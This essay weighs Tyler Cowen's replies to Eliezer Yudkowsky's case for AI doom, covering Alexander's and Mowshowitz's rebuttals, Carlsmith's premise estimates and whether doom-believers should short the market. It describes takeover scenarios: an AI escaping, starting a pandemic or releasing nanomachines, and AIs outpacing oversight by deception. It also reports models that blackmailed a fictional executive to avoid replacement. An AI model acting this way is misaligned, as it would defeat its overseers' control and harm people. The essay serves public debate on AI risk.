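# Tyler Cowen's responses to Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments for AI doom

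## What was Yudkowsky arguing when Cowen answered him?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tyler Cowen have publicly disagreed about artificial intelligence since 2023. Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of AI for more than two decades, holds that an AI much smarter than humans would almost certainly kill everyone. Cowen, an economist, thinks nobody is in a position to know this, and wants AI development to go ahead. The claim they dispute, that building AI much smarter than humans would probably lead to human extinction, is usually called "AI doom." It is one form of existential risk, which also includes the permanent ruin of humanity's future.

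Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and started LessWrong, the online forum where he and others first wrote up much of the case for AI doom. The New York Times called him "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher" in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). He works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

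Cowen is a professor at George Mason University, directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, and co-founded the economics blog Marginal Revolution. "I've never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world," he told the magazine The Point, in an interview quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. He has nonetheless funded some alignment research through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

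### The order of events

Cowen set out his position most fully in a 2023 blog essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He could only have been answering arguments Yudkowsky had made by then.

- 20 February 2023: the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023).
- 27 March 2023: Cowen posted *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*.
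- 29 March 2023: TIME published Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems.
- 6 April 2023: the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel released a four-hour conversation, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), which the two had recorded the day after the TIME article came out.
- 8 May 2023: Russ Roberts, host of the economics podcast EconTalk, released *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023).
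- 15 May 2023: Roberts released a separate episode with Cowen, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which Cowen asked the worriers for a more convincing case.
- 16 September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published their book in the United States, an event the institute marked with MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025).

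Cowen's best-known essay came out on 27 March, two days before the TIME article, so it cannot be a reply to it. The Bankless interview and many years of Yudkowsky's writing on LessWrong were already available, but Cowen cited neither the interview nor any particular post. He named "Eliezer" twice, once as an example of an extreme pessimist and once in a list of people who cannot foresee what AI will do. He otherwise directed his scorn at people who use old LessWrong concepts to argue themselves into alarm. His target seems to have been less any one text than a style of reasoning that Yudkowsky had taught to a great many people.

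### The argument, step by step

The argument kept the same basic structure from the Bankless interview to the book. MIRI's fullest short statement of it is *The Problem*, which the institute put on its website in February 2025. It appeared on LessWrong that August as *The problem* (2025).

The argument begins with the claim that AI will not stop at human level. MIRI's favourite precedent is the board game Go. Within a year, programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started from nothing and surpassed every human player after three days of practice. Hardware also supports the claim, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an engineer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. An AI that is better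 than people at everything is also better at designing AI, so AI could speed up its own progress. The end point is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at virtually every mental task.

In the *Full Transcript*, Yudkowsky explained the idea to the Bankless hosts by comparing it to market prices. An ordinary investor cannot expect to beat the price of Microsoft stock, because the price already reflects whatever the investor knows. Likewise, humanity could not expect to beat a superintelligence on any question or in any choice of action. David Hoffman, one of the hosts, asked whether this meant that nobody could know what lies past that point. Yudkowsky said no, because someone who plays Stockfish, a leading chess program, cannot predict its moves but can still be sure of losing. So he had publicly answered the charge of predicting the unpredictable five weeks before Cowen's essay.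 But the chess forecast works because everyone knows Stockfish's goal, and nobody knows what a future AI's goal would be, so the later steps of his argument have to make up for that missing knowledge.

The next claim is that very capable AI will pursue goals. MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome. The term doesn't imply emotion. A system that can finish long, difficult jobs must be able to get around the obstacles that keep arising, and MIRI worries that humans can be obstacles too. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody switches it off or changes the goal, and if it controls more resources. Yudkowsky stressed to Patel that this is a fact about the environment and doesn't require the machine to crave power. Companies are trying to build AI that persists through obstacles because customers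 will pay for it.

The argument depends most on its next claim, that nobody knows how to choose an AI's goals. Engineers build a modern AI by setting up a large mathematical structure and running an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in it until the outputs score well. This procedure selects for behaviour during training, and many different inner goals could produce the same behaviour there. Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is picking a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue, from inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, and thinks developers cannot yet give a system a goal of their choosing, even a bad one.

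Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Over millions of generations, natural selection "trained" our ancestors for one thing, the spread of their genes, yet they had no idea what genes were. They evolved to want sweet and fatty food, sex and much else that used to go along with reproduction. In modern cities, people with those same wants eat ice cream and use condoms. He expects that an AI trained for one goal will likewise develop different goals, and that the difference will show only when circumstances change.

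Patel pressed him on this more effectively than the Bankless hosts had. He pointed out that most people still have children, so in the only example we have, what humans want has not completely diverged from what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has yet offered parents healthier and smarter children on the condition that all their DNA be replaced, and that many would accept. That may be true, but he was supporting one forecast with another, about a choice no one has faced. Patel also suggested that systems trained on human writing might start out with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky compared them to an actress who can play any character on the internet without becoming one. When Patel asked whether such training at least improved the odds compared with a completely alien system, Yudkowsky granted that it might improve them tenfold, but said the baseline was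 so close to zero that this made no difference.

The chess comparison leaves open what an AI would be trying to achieve. Yudkowsky argues that he doesn't need to know, because most goals would lead to human extinction. He told Bankless that the AI neither loves nor hates people, who are "made of atoms that it can use for something else". MIRI lists three ways this could happen. A superintelligence could take the resources people live on, remove people because they might build a rival to it, or multiply its factories until waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. Asked about trade, by which a stronger party can gain from a weaker one, MIRI replies that people stopped keeping horses for work once they had cars. It also warns that not knowing the details doesn't make the odds even, just as a lottery ticket will either win or lose but doesn't have a one-half chance of winning.

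This step requires the AI to be able to win as well as to have a reason to fight. MIRI imagines the AI as, at a minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do. It concedes that they would not invent things ten thousand times faster, since experiments take time, but expects them to find ways to need fewer experiments. On Bankless, Yudkowsky sketched a system that emails orders to a laboratory, pays an unwitting person to mix the contents of some parcels, and releases microscopic machines that kill everyone in the same second. He offered this plan as a lower bound, since he could think of it himself. The book replaces it with a slower, three-chapter story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and only afterwards becomes a superintelligence.

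Last, Yudkowsky argued that there would be no second attempt. He told the Bankless hosts that people would solve alignment with "unlimited free retries and 50 years", much as AI researchers took about seventy years to do what their predecessors in 1955 had hoped to do in a summer. Scientists usually learn how hard a problem is by failing at it, but here the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. In MIRI's view, tests on weaker systems do not solve this, because an AI's good behaviour when it has no chance of seizing power is little evidence of how an AI would behave when it has one. When Patel proposed having AI systems do the alignment research, Yudkowsky answered that people could not check the work. He said that for a decade they had been unable to settle whether he or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was right, even though both were honest humans.

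### How sure he is, and where critics push back

Yudkowsky was very sure that AI would kill everyone. When Kevin Roose of The New York Times first met him, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5 percent. Asked on Bankless what a good outcome would look like, he answered that it "looks like me being wrong". MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments take no aggressive action soon. The book's thesis is conditional, since Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that anyone must build superintelligence. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes them as writing that if anyone builds it with anything like present techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky dislikes giving a single probability of doom. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reports that he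 would instead ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction.

Yudkowsky was less sure about timing. In February 2023 he doubted that language models like ChatGPT would lead to the end of the world. By the Patel interview, GPT-4 had surprised him, and he was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 would not end it. He also admitted that AI was spending longer near human level than he had pictured.

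If the five steps were independent, 90 percent confidence in the conclusion would require about 98 percent confidence in each step, and 99.5 percent would require about 99.9 percent. MIRI would reject this calculation because it thinks many separate paths lead to the same disaster. But that reply mostly supports the step about how an AI might kill people, and gives less support to the claims that training cannot instil the right goals and that there is only one try.

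Critics have concentrated on those points. The blog Bayesian Investor accepts that AI will pass human level and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, but disagrees with MIRI mainly about how hard adequate alignment is. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* objects that the book bases its prediction of strange goals on the evolution analogy without addressing how evolution differs from AI training. Kraus describes some of these differences, noting that no engineer could pause evolution, look at how it was going, add test cases and change course. He also doubts that a misaligned AI would necessarily win, because better laboratory security, monitoring by other AI systems and billions of competing agents could all hinder it.

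Critics also question how fast AI would advance. The economist Robin Hanson, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, gave less than a 1 percent chance that a sudden AI takeoff ends the world, as Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *The Problem*, who took the danger seriously, complained that it assumes a very fast takeoff without saying so and therefore leaves out important steps. What if people had two years with AI of roughly human ability before anything stronger arrived? Kraus similarly argues that the book never shows why there should be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everybody.

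This seems the strongest objection, because the two weakest steps in the argument depend on each other. Humanity could survive clumsy control over an AI's goals if engineers could watch it fail and correct it, and could survive having only one try if the control were good. Yudkowsky's argument requires both clumsy control and a single try, and a gradual approach to superintelligence would weaken the case for each. It would not refute him, since a last untested step might remain however slow the approach.

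### The allies who answered Cowen

Other people made most of the case for Yudkowsky's side of the exchange. Scott Alexander answered Cowen's essay within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accused Cowen of moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Yet Alexander did not share Yudkowsky's conclusion. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent and wrote that in most futures "we get through okay". His estimate was far above the 5 to 10 percent he cited as the median answer in a survey of AI researchers, but far below anything Yudkowsky would accept. Alexander was defending the practice of making an estimate at all, and his objection to Cowen would hold even if several steps in Yudkowsky's argument failed.

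Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, went through the essay paragraph by paragraph. He is closer to Yudkowsky in mood, but his argument depends on fewer claims. He argues that things that are smarter and faster than people, can copy themselves and have been given a goal will by default take control of the future, whether or not they redesign themselves. He thought the detailed LessWrong debates were worth having but denied that the conclusion depended on them. He was more resigned than Yudkowsky about policy. Shortly before Yudkowsky called in TIME for a worldwide halt, Mowshowitz wrote that he had no hope of preventing even GPT-5, whether or not preventing it was a good idea.

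## Can anyone predict what AI will do to humanity?

In his essay of 27 March 2023, Cowen objected to any attempt to work out by argument what AI will eventually do, whether the conclusion was pessimistic or optimistic. He did not dispute the individual steps of Yudkowsky's argument.

### Fire and the printing press

Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that most living Americans have never experienced a truly radical technological change, so they have no practice in thinking about one. He argued that people who did live through such changes foresaw their effects no better. When printing began, nobody had any real idea that it would help bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He made the same point about fossil fuels and fire. Cowen accepts that people can forecast the short term, if imperfectly, but says nobody can predict further ahead: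 "Not you, not Eliezer, not Sam Altman".

Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". On this view, extinction is a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might describe. He called Yudkowsky's extreme pessimism a "cope", slang for a belief that people adopt because it makes a hard situation easier to bear, and applied the word to nearly every other response he had seen, including the optimists'. He still favoured work on alignment, as he would favour work to improve any other technology.

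Cowen also tried to explain why intelligent people talk themselves into alarm. Because it is easier to destroy than to create, a story of ruin is shorter than one in which society adapts, and much of the adaptation depends on adjustments that nobody has thought of yet. In 1900, about 40 percent of American workers farmed. Someone who knew that machines would cut that share below 2 percent could easily have described mass unemployment, but could hardly have described the software industry. Cowen argued that people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow gloomier the longer they continue, without learning anything, and end up with an "illusion of predictability". He therefore refused to argue on the pessimists' terms.

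Cowen said that at some point one's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to take over. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that social order emerges from the reactions of millions of people, each of whom knows things no planner does. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on future discoveries, and anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it.

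When The Free Press reprinted Cowen's essay in May 2023, the editor introduced it as an argument that nobody can stop AI, which is a separate claim from saying that nobody can predict its effects. Being unable to predict the future is not by itself a reason to go ahead, and Cowen's conclusion that "we should take the plunge" also depended on claims about China, the end of a stable era and the poor prospects for international cooperation.

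### Alexander's three readings

Scott Alexander called the mistake he saw in the essay the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that people had made it for years about the timing of advanced AI, assuming it was far off because nobody knew when it would come. He would normally have tried to state an opponent's case in its strongest form, but he had trouble working out what that was, so he offered three guesses.

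One was that Cowen was relying on a base rate. On this reading, things that could kill all of humanity almost never do, so anyone who predicts extinction needs strong evidence, and radical uncertainty means there isn't any. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, and nobody has any idea what it will do. It would be strange to conclude that the ship was safe, and there is no base rate for how often such ships kill everybody.

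Anyone can estimate the risk from a reference class, a set of past cases used to calculate a base rate, but the estimate depends on which class they choose. Humanity has survived all of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests a risk of about 0 percent. Alexander countered that a more intelligent human-like species has succeeded an older one about a dozen times, and the older one disappeared each time, which suggests a risk of about 100 percent. People on LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

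Both figures are less certain than they look. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a chance from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives 1 in 102, or about 1 percent, for the inventions and 13 in 14, or about 93 percent, for the species. The record of inventions is also biased, since nobody would be around to count one that had killed everyone. The record of species is an imperfect comparison because *Australopithecus* did not design *Homo habilis*, and an older species may sometimes have evolved into the newer one without being wiped out. A reader on Astral Codex Ten disputed the wider idea that greater intelligence brings domination, pointing out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but could not easily get rid of them. The reader thought human intelligence differed in kind from that of other animals and saw no evidence that AI would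 make another such leap.

Other people choose other reference classes. Robin Hanson extrapolates from past economic growth, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that within a few centuries the world economy may start doubling every few months instead of every fifteen years. The post's author, who belongs to the "Eliezer AI-risk camp", was no less worried after reading the forecast. Alexander claimed only that Cowen would have to argue for his reference class, not that Alexander's own was the right one.

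Alexander next guessed that Cowen was counting outcomes. Suppose someone lists 100 possibilities for the starship. The aliens might want to study us, or to buy uranium, or they might have died long ago. Only one item on the list is "the aliens kill all humans", so the risk seems to be 1 percent. If the person thinks of another 100 harmless outcomes, the estimate falls to 0.5 percent, although nobody has learned anything about the ship.

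The same trick can also inflate the risk. If one keeps the 99 harmless outcomes but splits the fatal one into 100 versions (the aliens kill us for our water, as a precaution, or by accident with their exhaust), 100 of the 199 items are fatal, and the risk becomes about 50 percent. Counting fails because the items are not equally likely, and some cover far more possibilities than others. Cowen's claim that all specific scenarios are unlikely also doesn't establish whether the total risk is high or low. If there are a thousand detailed AI futures, each with a probability of 0.1 percent, the total risk is 30 percent if 300 of them end in extinction and 0.3 percent if three do.

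Alexander's last guess was that Cowen assigned zero probability to anything unproven. He compared this to early 2020, when doctors said there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people, though no one had yet studied it. Someone who lacks proof either way still has to make a best guess. One of Alexander's readers called the dispute over the burden of proof "null hypothesis football", because one side assumes AI is safe until someone shows it is dangerous and the other assumes the reverse.

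This last reading is unfair to Cowen, who never said the chance was zero. But Alexander had a good reason to press him on what "distant" meant, since it could cover 1 percent or 33 percent, which call for very different behaviour. Other people were willing to give numbers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10 percent or higher. Cowen could reply that these researchers may share an illusion of predictability, which a survey of their opinions cannot rule out.

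Alexander went too far when he proposed a rule for total ignorance. If you know nothing about whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", he wrote, you should say there is a 50 percent chance that they are. The rule would also give a 50 percent chance each to AI killing everyone with a pandemic, by taking the resources people need, and by overheating the Earth. Only one of these can be the cause of human extinction, so their probabilities can't total more than 100 percent, but under the rule they total 150. The rule has the same defect as the list of starship outcomes, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Alexander's own estimate of 33 percent didn't come from the rule but, he said, from having thought about the question a lot, which is what Cowen distrusts.

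### Is doom a specific scenario?

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen that nearly every technology of the past ten thousand years was worth building, but disagreed about what counts as a specific scenario. He thought that an observer at the discovery of fire, with no notion of a steam engine, could have predicted that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. He cited the myth of Prometheus. In the version he had learned, the gods forbid humans fire because they fear that humans will displace them, as the gods had displaced the Titans.

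The example is weaker than he made it sound, because the Greeks told that story hundreds of thousands of years after people first used fire, and a fair prediction is easy to write once the result is known. Still, as in Yudkowsky's chess comparison, a rough forecast can be right even when every detailed one is wrong.

Mowshowitz's rough prediction was that AI would take control of the future, and he thought that however this happened, most of what followed would be bad by his values. He denied that pessimists base their case on destruction being easy. In his view, creation has usually prevailed over destruction because humans, the only strong intelligence around, were pushing for it, and their tools had no aims of their own. He argued that the Earth suits people because they have arranged it that way, and he saw no reason to expect this to last if something else does the arranging.

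He then used agnosticism against Cowen. If we know nothing about what will happen, he suggested, we should consider the ways matter could be arranged, or the minds that could exist. Very few would preserve anything people care about. On this view, survival requires many things to go right, and any other outcome is doom.

Part of this does not require the foresight that Cowen says nobody has. If machines far more capable than people pursue their own goals and nobody can correct them, it is close to true by definition that the machines will decide what happens. It was also easy to predict in 2023 that people would give AI systems goals, since programmers were already turning GPT models into agents that act on their own. Cowen allows forecasts of that kind.

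The rest of Mowshowitz's argument is harder to defend. He argued that most futures are bad because most arrangements of matter are bad. Like the starship argument, this relies on counting possibilities, though here the count favours doom. Engineers do not pick an AI at random from all possible minds. They train it towards what they want, and may or may not succeed, so Mowshowitz needs a view about how training will turn out in systems that do not exist yet. He also expected the safety methods that work now to suddenly stop working at the worst possible moment, which is a forecast about timing as well as outcome.

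*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on whether natural selection would make AIs selfish, separates these two parts of the problem. It accepts that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. But it argues that even a ruthless market probably wouldn't favour selfish AIs as long as people plan which ones to develop. So Mowshowitz doesn't need a detailed story about nanotechnology or pandemics, but he does need to predict that people will lose control of the systems they are selecting. That prediction may well be right, but it is also the kind of medium-term claim about a new technology that Cowen had in mind.

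### What agnosticism does to each side's confidence

Cowen's case is best taken as advice to trust arguments for ruin less than people are inclined to, because long verbal arguments about unprecedented things are often wrong and arguments for ruin may be easier to produce than arguments for order. The spread of expert opinion supports him. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree almost as much as two people can. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists, as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere that he thinks the risk is over 50 percent. The two figures may be consistent, since only the first has a deadline. But when well-informed people have argued for years and still disagree this much, their arguments are probably not very reliable.

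A simple formula shows how much a discount would matter. Let *p* be the probability of doom if an argument is sound, *r* the chance that it is sound, and *b* the probability one would otherwise accept. The overall estimate is then

*r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

If *p* is Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent and *b* is the 1 percent from the record of inventions, someone who gives his argument an even chance of being sound should put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. Someone who gives it one chance in ten should still put the risk at about 11 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent must give the argument about one chance in a hundred, and it is hard to see how a person who claims to know nothing about the future could be that sure it fails.

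So agnosticism should greatly lower Yudkowsky's estimate, but also raise the estimate of anyone who began near zero. If Yudkowsky thinks there is a 10 percent chance that later evidence will rightly bring his estimate down to 90 percent, it cannot consistently be above 99 percent today. Likewise, someone who sees a 10 percent chance of rightly raising their estimate to 5 percent should already put the risk at 0.5 percent or more.

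Yudkowsky would answer that he can be uncertain about when AI will surpass humans and still be confident about what will follow. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away, yet it expects extinction whenever that AI arrives if methods do not improve. These views are consistent, but the confidence in extinction must rest on Yudkowsky's claims about an AI's goals and about humanity having only one try. Those claims are also about future systems, and 99.5 percent confidence in either is hard to justify.

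Some people who are as uncertain as Cowen thinks we should be have drawn a different practical lesson. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explained that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. With so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think about the problem. He noted that if mathematicians reduced the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

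A thorough agnostic could reply that if nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can tell whether a given safety project makes extinction more or less likely. But that reply would equally undermine the case for Cowen's own grants for alignment research and his advice to "take the plunge".

### Cowen's own forecasts

Cowen has not always been agnostic. In an interview he gave before the release of GPT-4, which Book Haven excerpted, he rejected the doom scenario because AI did not then interact with the physical world in a way that would let it destroy anything and because, he said, "It doesn't think." That argument weakens as the technology changes. Even in the March essay, he made a long-run forecast when he wrote that the good from radical technological change would "considerably outweigh the bad".

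Cowen went further the following month, when Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans and put the chance of doom above 80 percent. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen asked him for a formal model and suggested two ideas it should include. The first was that people reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, so for a while at least AIs will evolve to please people, though Cowen admitted that what this meant in the long run was unclear. The second was that people can design contracts that give an AI a reason to do its work well, as employers do with staff.

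In Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), Cowen judged the selection pressures on AI models to be "relatively benign". He made a major exception for armies, which may buy AI to kill people, but because armies also prize obedience, he thought the danger came from evil or badly mistaken humans rather than the machines. That same year, he told readers of The Free Press that "Not much" could stop or significantly slow AI's advance. The second forecast is fairly consistent with the 2023 essay, since one can predict that a technology will spread without predicting its effects, but the first is not, because it concerns how AI systems will tend to behave towards people.

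This suggests that Cowen's calm comes less from agnosticism than from an economist's view of how customers shape products. That view answers Yudkowsky better than agnosticism does, because it bears on whether AI will have dangerous goals. Yudkowsky would repeat that good behaviour from a weak AI is little evidence about a strong one. But to have that argument, Cowen would have to argue back on the pessimists' terms.

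Cowen does not seem to have replied on Marginal Revolution to either Alexander's three readings or Mowshowitz's paragraph-by-paragraph response. His closest reply came on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, in 2025, when a listener said it was depressing to watch him and Mowshowitz talk past each other. "It should be depressing," Cowen answered. He said that the worriers had failed to win over academic referees, markets or most expert forecasters, and that the "burden of proof is on them". He didn't mention fire or the printing press, or say that the future was unknowable. Of Alexander's three readings, this answer is closest to the one about proof, but it is milder because Cowen did not say that an unproven risk is zero.

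## Do the warnings need a formal model, and should believers bet on them?

Russ Roberts interviewed Cowen on EconTalk in May 2023, a week after releasing his conversation with Yudkowsky. Cowen gave what he called "my initial response to Eliezer", probably his most direct comment on any of Yudkowsky's podcast appearances. He said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and nobody had one. With COVID and climate change, he said, anyone can judge whether a model's assumptions are reasonable and compare its predictions with data. But he said that people had seriously discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, for about 20 years, and "there isn't a single model done".

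Cowen said the worriers felt that nobody had listened to them, but that he was inviting them to "join the discourse of science". He said they instead wrote very long online pieces that "stack arguments vertically and raise the level of anxiety", which he considered a bad way to communicate risk. His March essay had held that nobody could foresee AI's long-run effects, but in May he named something that might change his mind.

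### The models people offered him

Cowen made several demands at once when he compared the AI warnings with COVID. An epidemic model has equations, and researchers can estimate how many people each patient infects, forecast next month's cases and then count them. Other experts review the work. People who answered Cowen often met one of these demands while he was asking for another.

Online readers suggested three models that Cowen might have missed. Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train an AI with an amount of computation based on the human brain. Tom Davidson simulated how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. David Roodman fitted an equation for economic growth to thousands of years of history. All three used mathematics and data, but as another reader pointed out, none included the step where the AI kills everyone.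 Rob Bensinger of MIRI covered that step in a structured argument for "AGI ruin", written with the philosopher David Chalmers in mind, so that a critic could pick out a premise to deny. That format would suit a philosopher better than an economist, since it had no equations for Cowen to test.

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on the danger, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), was already two years old. It split the case for concern into six premises and estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true. Joseph Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety work.

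| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would gain it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
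| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| AI systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent, then raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

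Yudkowsky thinks calculations like this commit what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so the more steps they divide an argument into, the less likely its conclusion seems. Carlsmith took the objection seriously and tried a version with only three premises. It again gave about 5 percent (65% × 35% × 20%), though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also noted that AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false, so the product is a lower bound.

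The calculation is most useful for locating disagreements. Treating the first two premises as certain, on the grounds that developers will clearly build such AI and want to, raises the risk from 5 to about 10 percent. Also raising the third and fifth to 90 percent brings it to 50 percent. So most of the gap between Carlsmith and Yudkowsky comes from their views on how hard alignment is and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The arithmetic cannot settle either question, because every number is Carlsmith's own judgement.

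Carlsmith shared some of Cowen's distrust. He suspected that visions of the future "of this type" would generally be wrong, and he noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it. But he thought people could do better than "brute agnosticism", because whatever they do about the future is a kind of bet on it.

A reader later built a small computer simulation in which alignment at first improves, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The reader considered it too simple to be strong evidence and reported that Cowen agreed, calling it "cool, but not actual evidence". That seems right, since the collapse follows from the reader's assumptions about deception and oversight. Another person opened a market on the prediction site Manifold on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge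 by 15 October 2023 that someone had developed an "actual mathematical model" of the risk. Cowen does not seem to have done so.

### What the worriers can now show

Economists have since built formal models that include extinction. Charles Jones of Stanford published one in a peer-reviewed journal, *American Economic Review: Insights*, in 2024. The newsletter Faster, Please! described another, *The Economics of p(doom)* by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner. It implies that if people are as averse to risk as research suggests, they should accept advanced AI only if its chance of causing extinction is below 1 in 100,000. Both models take the chance of extinction as an input, so they can help a government decide how much risk to accept for faster growth, but they can't show whether Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent or Carlsmith's 5 percent is closer to the truth.

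Researchers have made more progress in finding data on the separate steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examined evidence for claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises. It found many cases in which AI systems exploited loopholes in the goals developers had set, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. Such examples have since appeared, at least in artificial tests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced.

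So Cowen can no longer say that there are no formal models, and at least one has passed peer review. But he still lacks a model that derives the chance of extinction from assumptions that researchers have tested. If Yudkowsky is right that humanity gets only one try, the decisive data could never arrive in time. That is a fair reason not to wait for the data, but it does not strengthen the existing evidence. Climate scientists also forecast conditions that nobody has observed, but they rely on well-tested physics and can check their models against past temperatures. Researchers have no comparably tested theory of how training shapes an AI's goals, and no comparable record to check one against.

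### Should someone who expects doom be short the market?

Cowen proposed another test in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (October 2024). He argued that people who expect AI to wreck the world should short the market, meaning they should take a financial position that gains if asset prices fall. The post was aimed at effective altruists in general rather than Yudkowsky in particular. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI.

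Cowen listed ten replies he had heard and considered mistaken. Some people told him they didn't want to gamble, didn't know how to short the market, or weren't buying stocks anyway. Others asked whether the market had predicted Hitler, or said they had made money on the AI chip company Nvidia and expected to make more. The rest said they didn't know when the world would end, that it might end too suddenly for them to cash in, that they wouldn't need money if it did, or that things would be wonderful if it didn't. Cowen answered the first reply by saying that a short position is a hedge, not a gamble, for people who believe the warnings. He left most of the other replies for readers to refute, with help from AI models if they needed it.

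One reader asked Anthropic's Claude for help and got an answer less favourable to Cowen. The reader told it to assume a 10 percent chance of a very bad outcome four to twenty years away. Claude considered long-dated options, funds that gain when markets become turbulent, gold and bitcoin, and concluded that nothing on the market really fitted. The reader also found that one of the turbulence funds had lost 90 percent of its value in about five years. Even at its peak during the COVID crash, it had only returned to its level of three and a half years earlier.

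A simple example shows why the timing matters. Suppose an investor borrows 100 shares of an index fund and sells them for $100 each. Five years later, a series of AI disasters has driven the price down to $60. The investor buys the shares back for $6,000, returns them and keeps $4,000, leaving aside fees and dividends. If everyone dies three years later, the investor has still had time to spend the money.

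Suppose AI makes companies richer and the price climbs to $200 by the eighth year, when everyone suddenly dies. The investor was right about extinction but never had a chance to profit from it. Closing the position near the end would have cost $20,000, and the broker would probably have demanded more cash or closed it at a loss long before then.

Many worriers expect a boom like this. The blog Model Thinking developed the point in a November 2024 post that another blog excerpted as *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025). It modelled an investor who can buy safe bonds, an AI stock and a non-AI stock, and found that a higher chance of doom should not change how the investor divides the money between them. The textbook version with one stock shows why. The best share of savings to hold in the stock is

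(*μ* − *r*) / (*η* × *σ*²),

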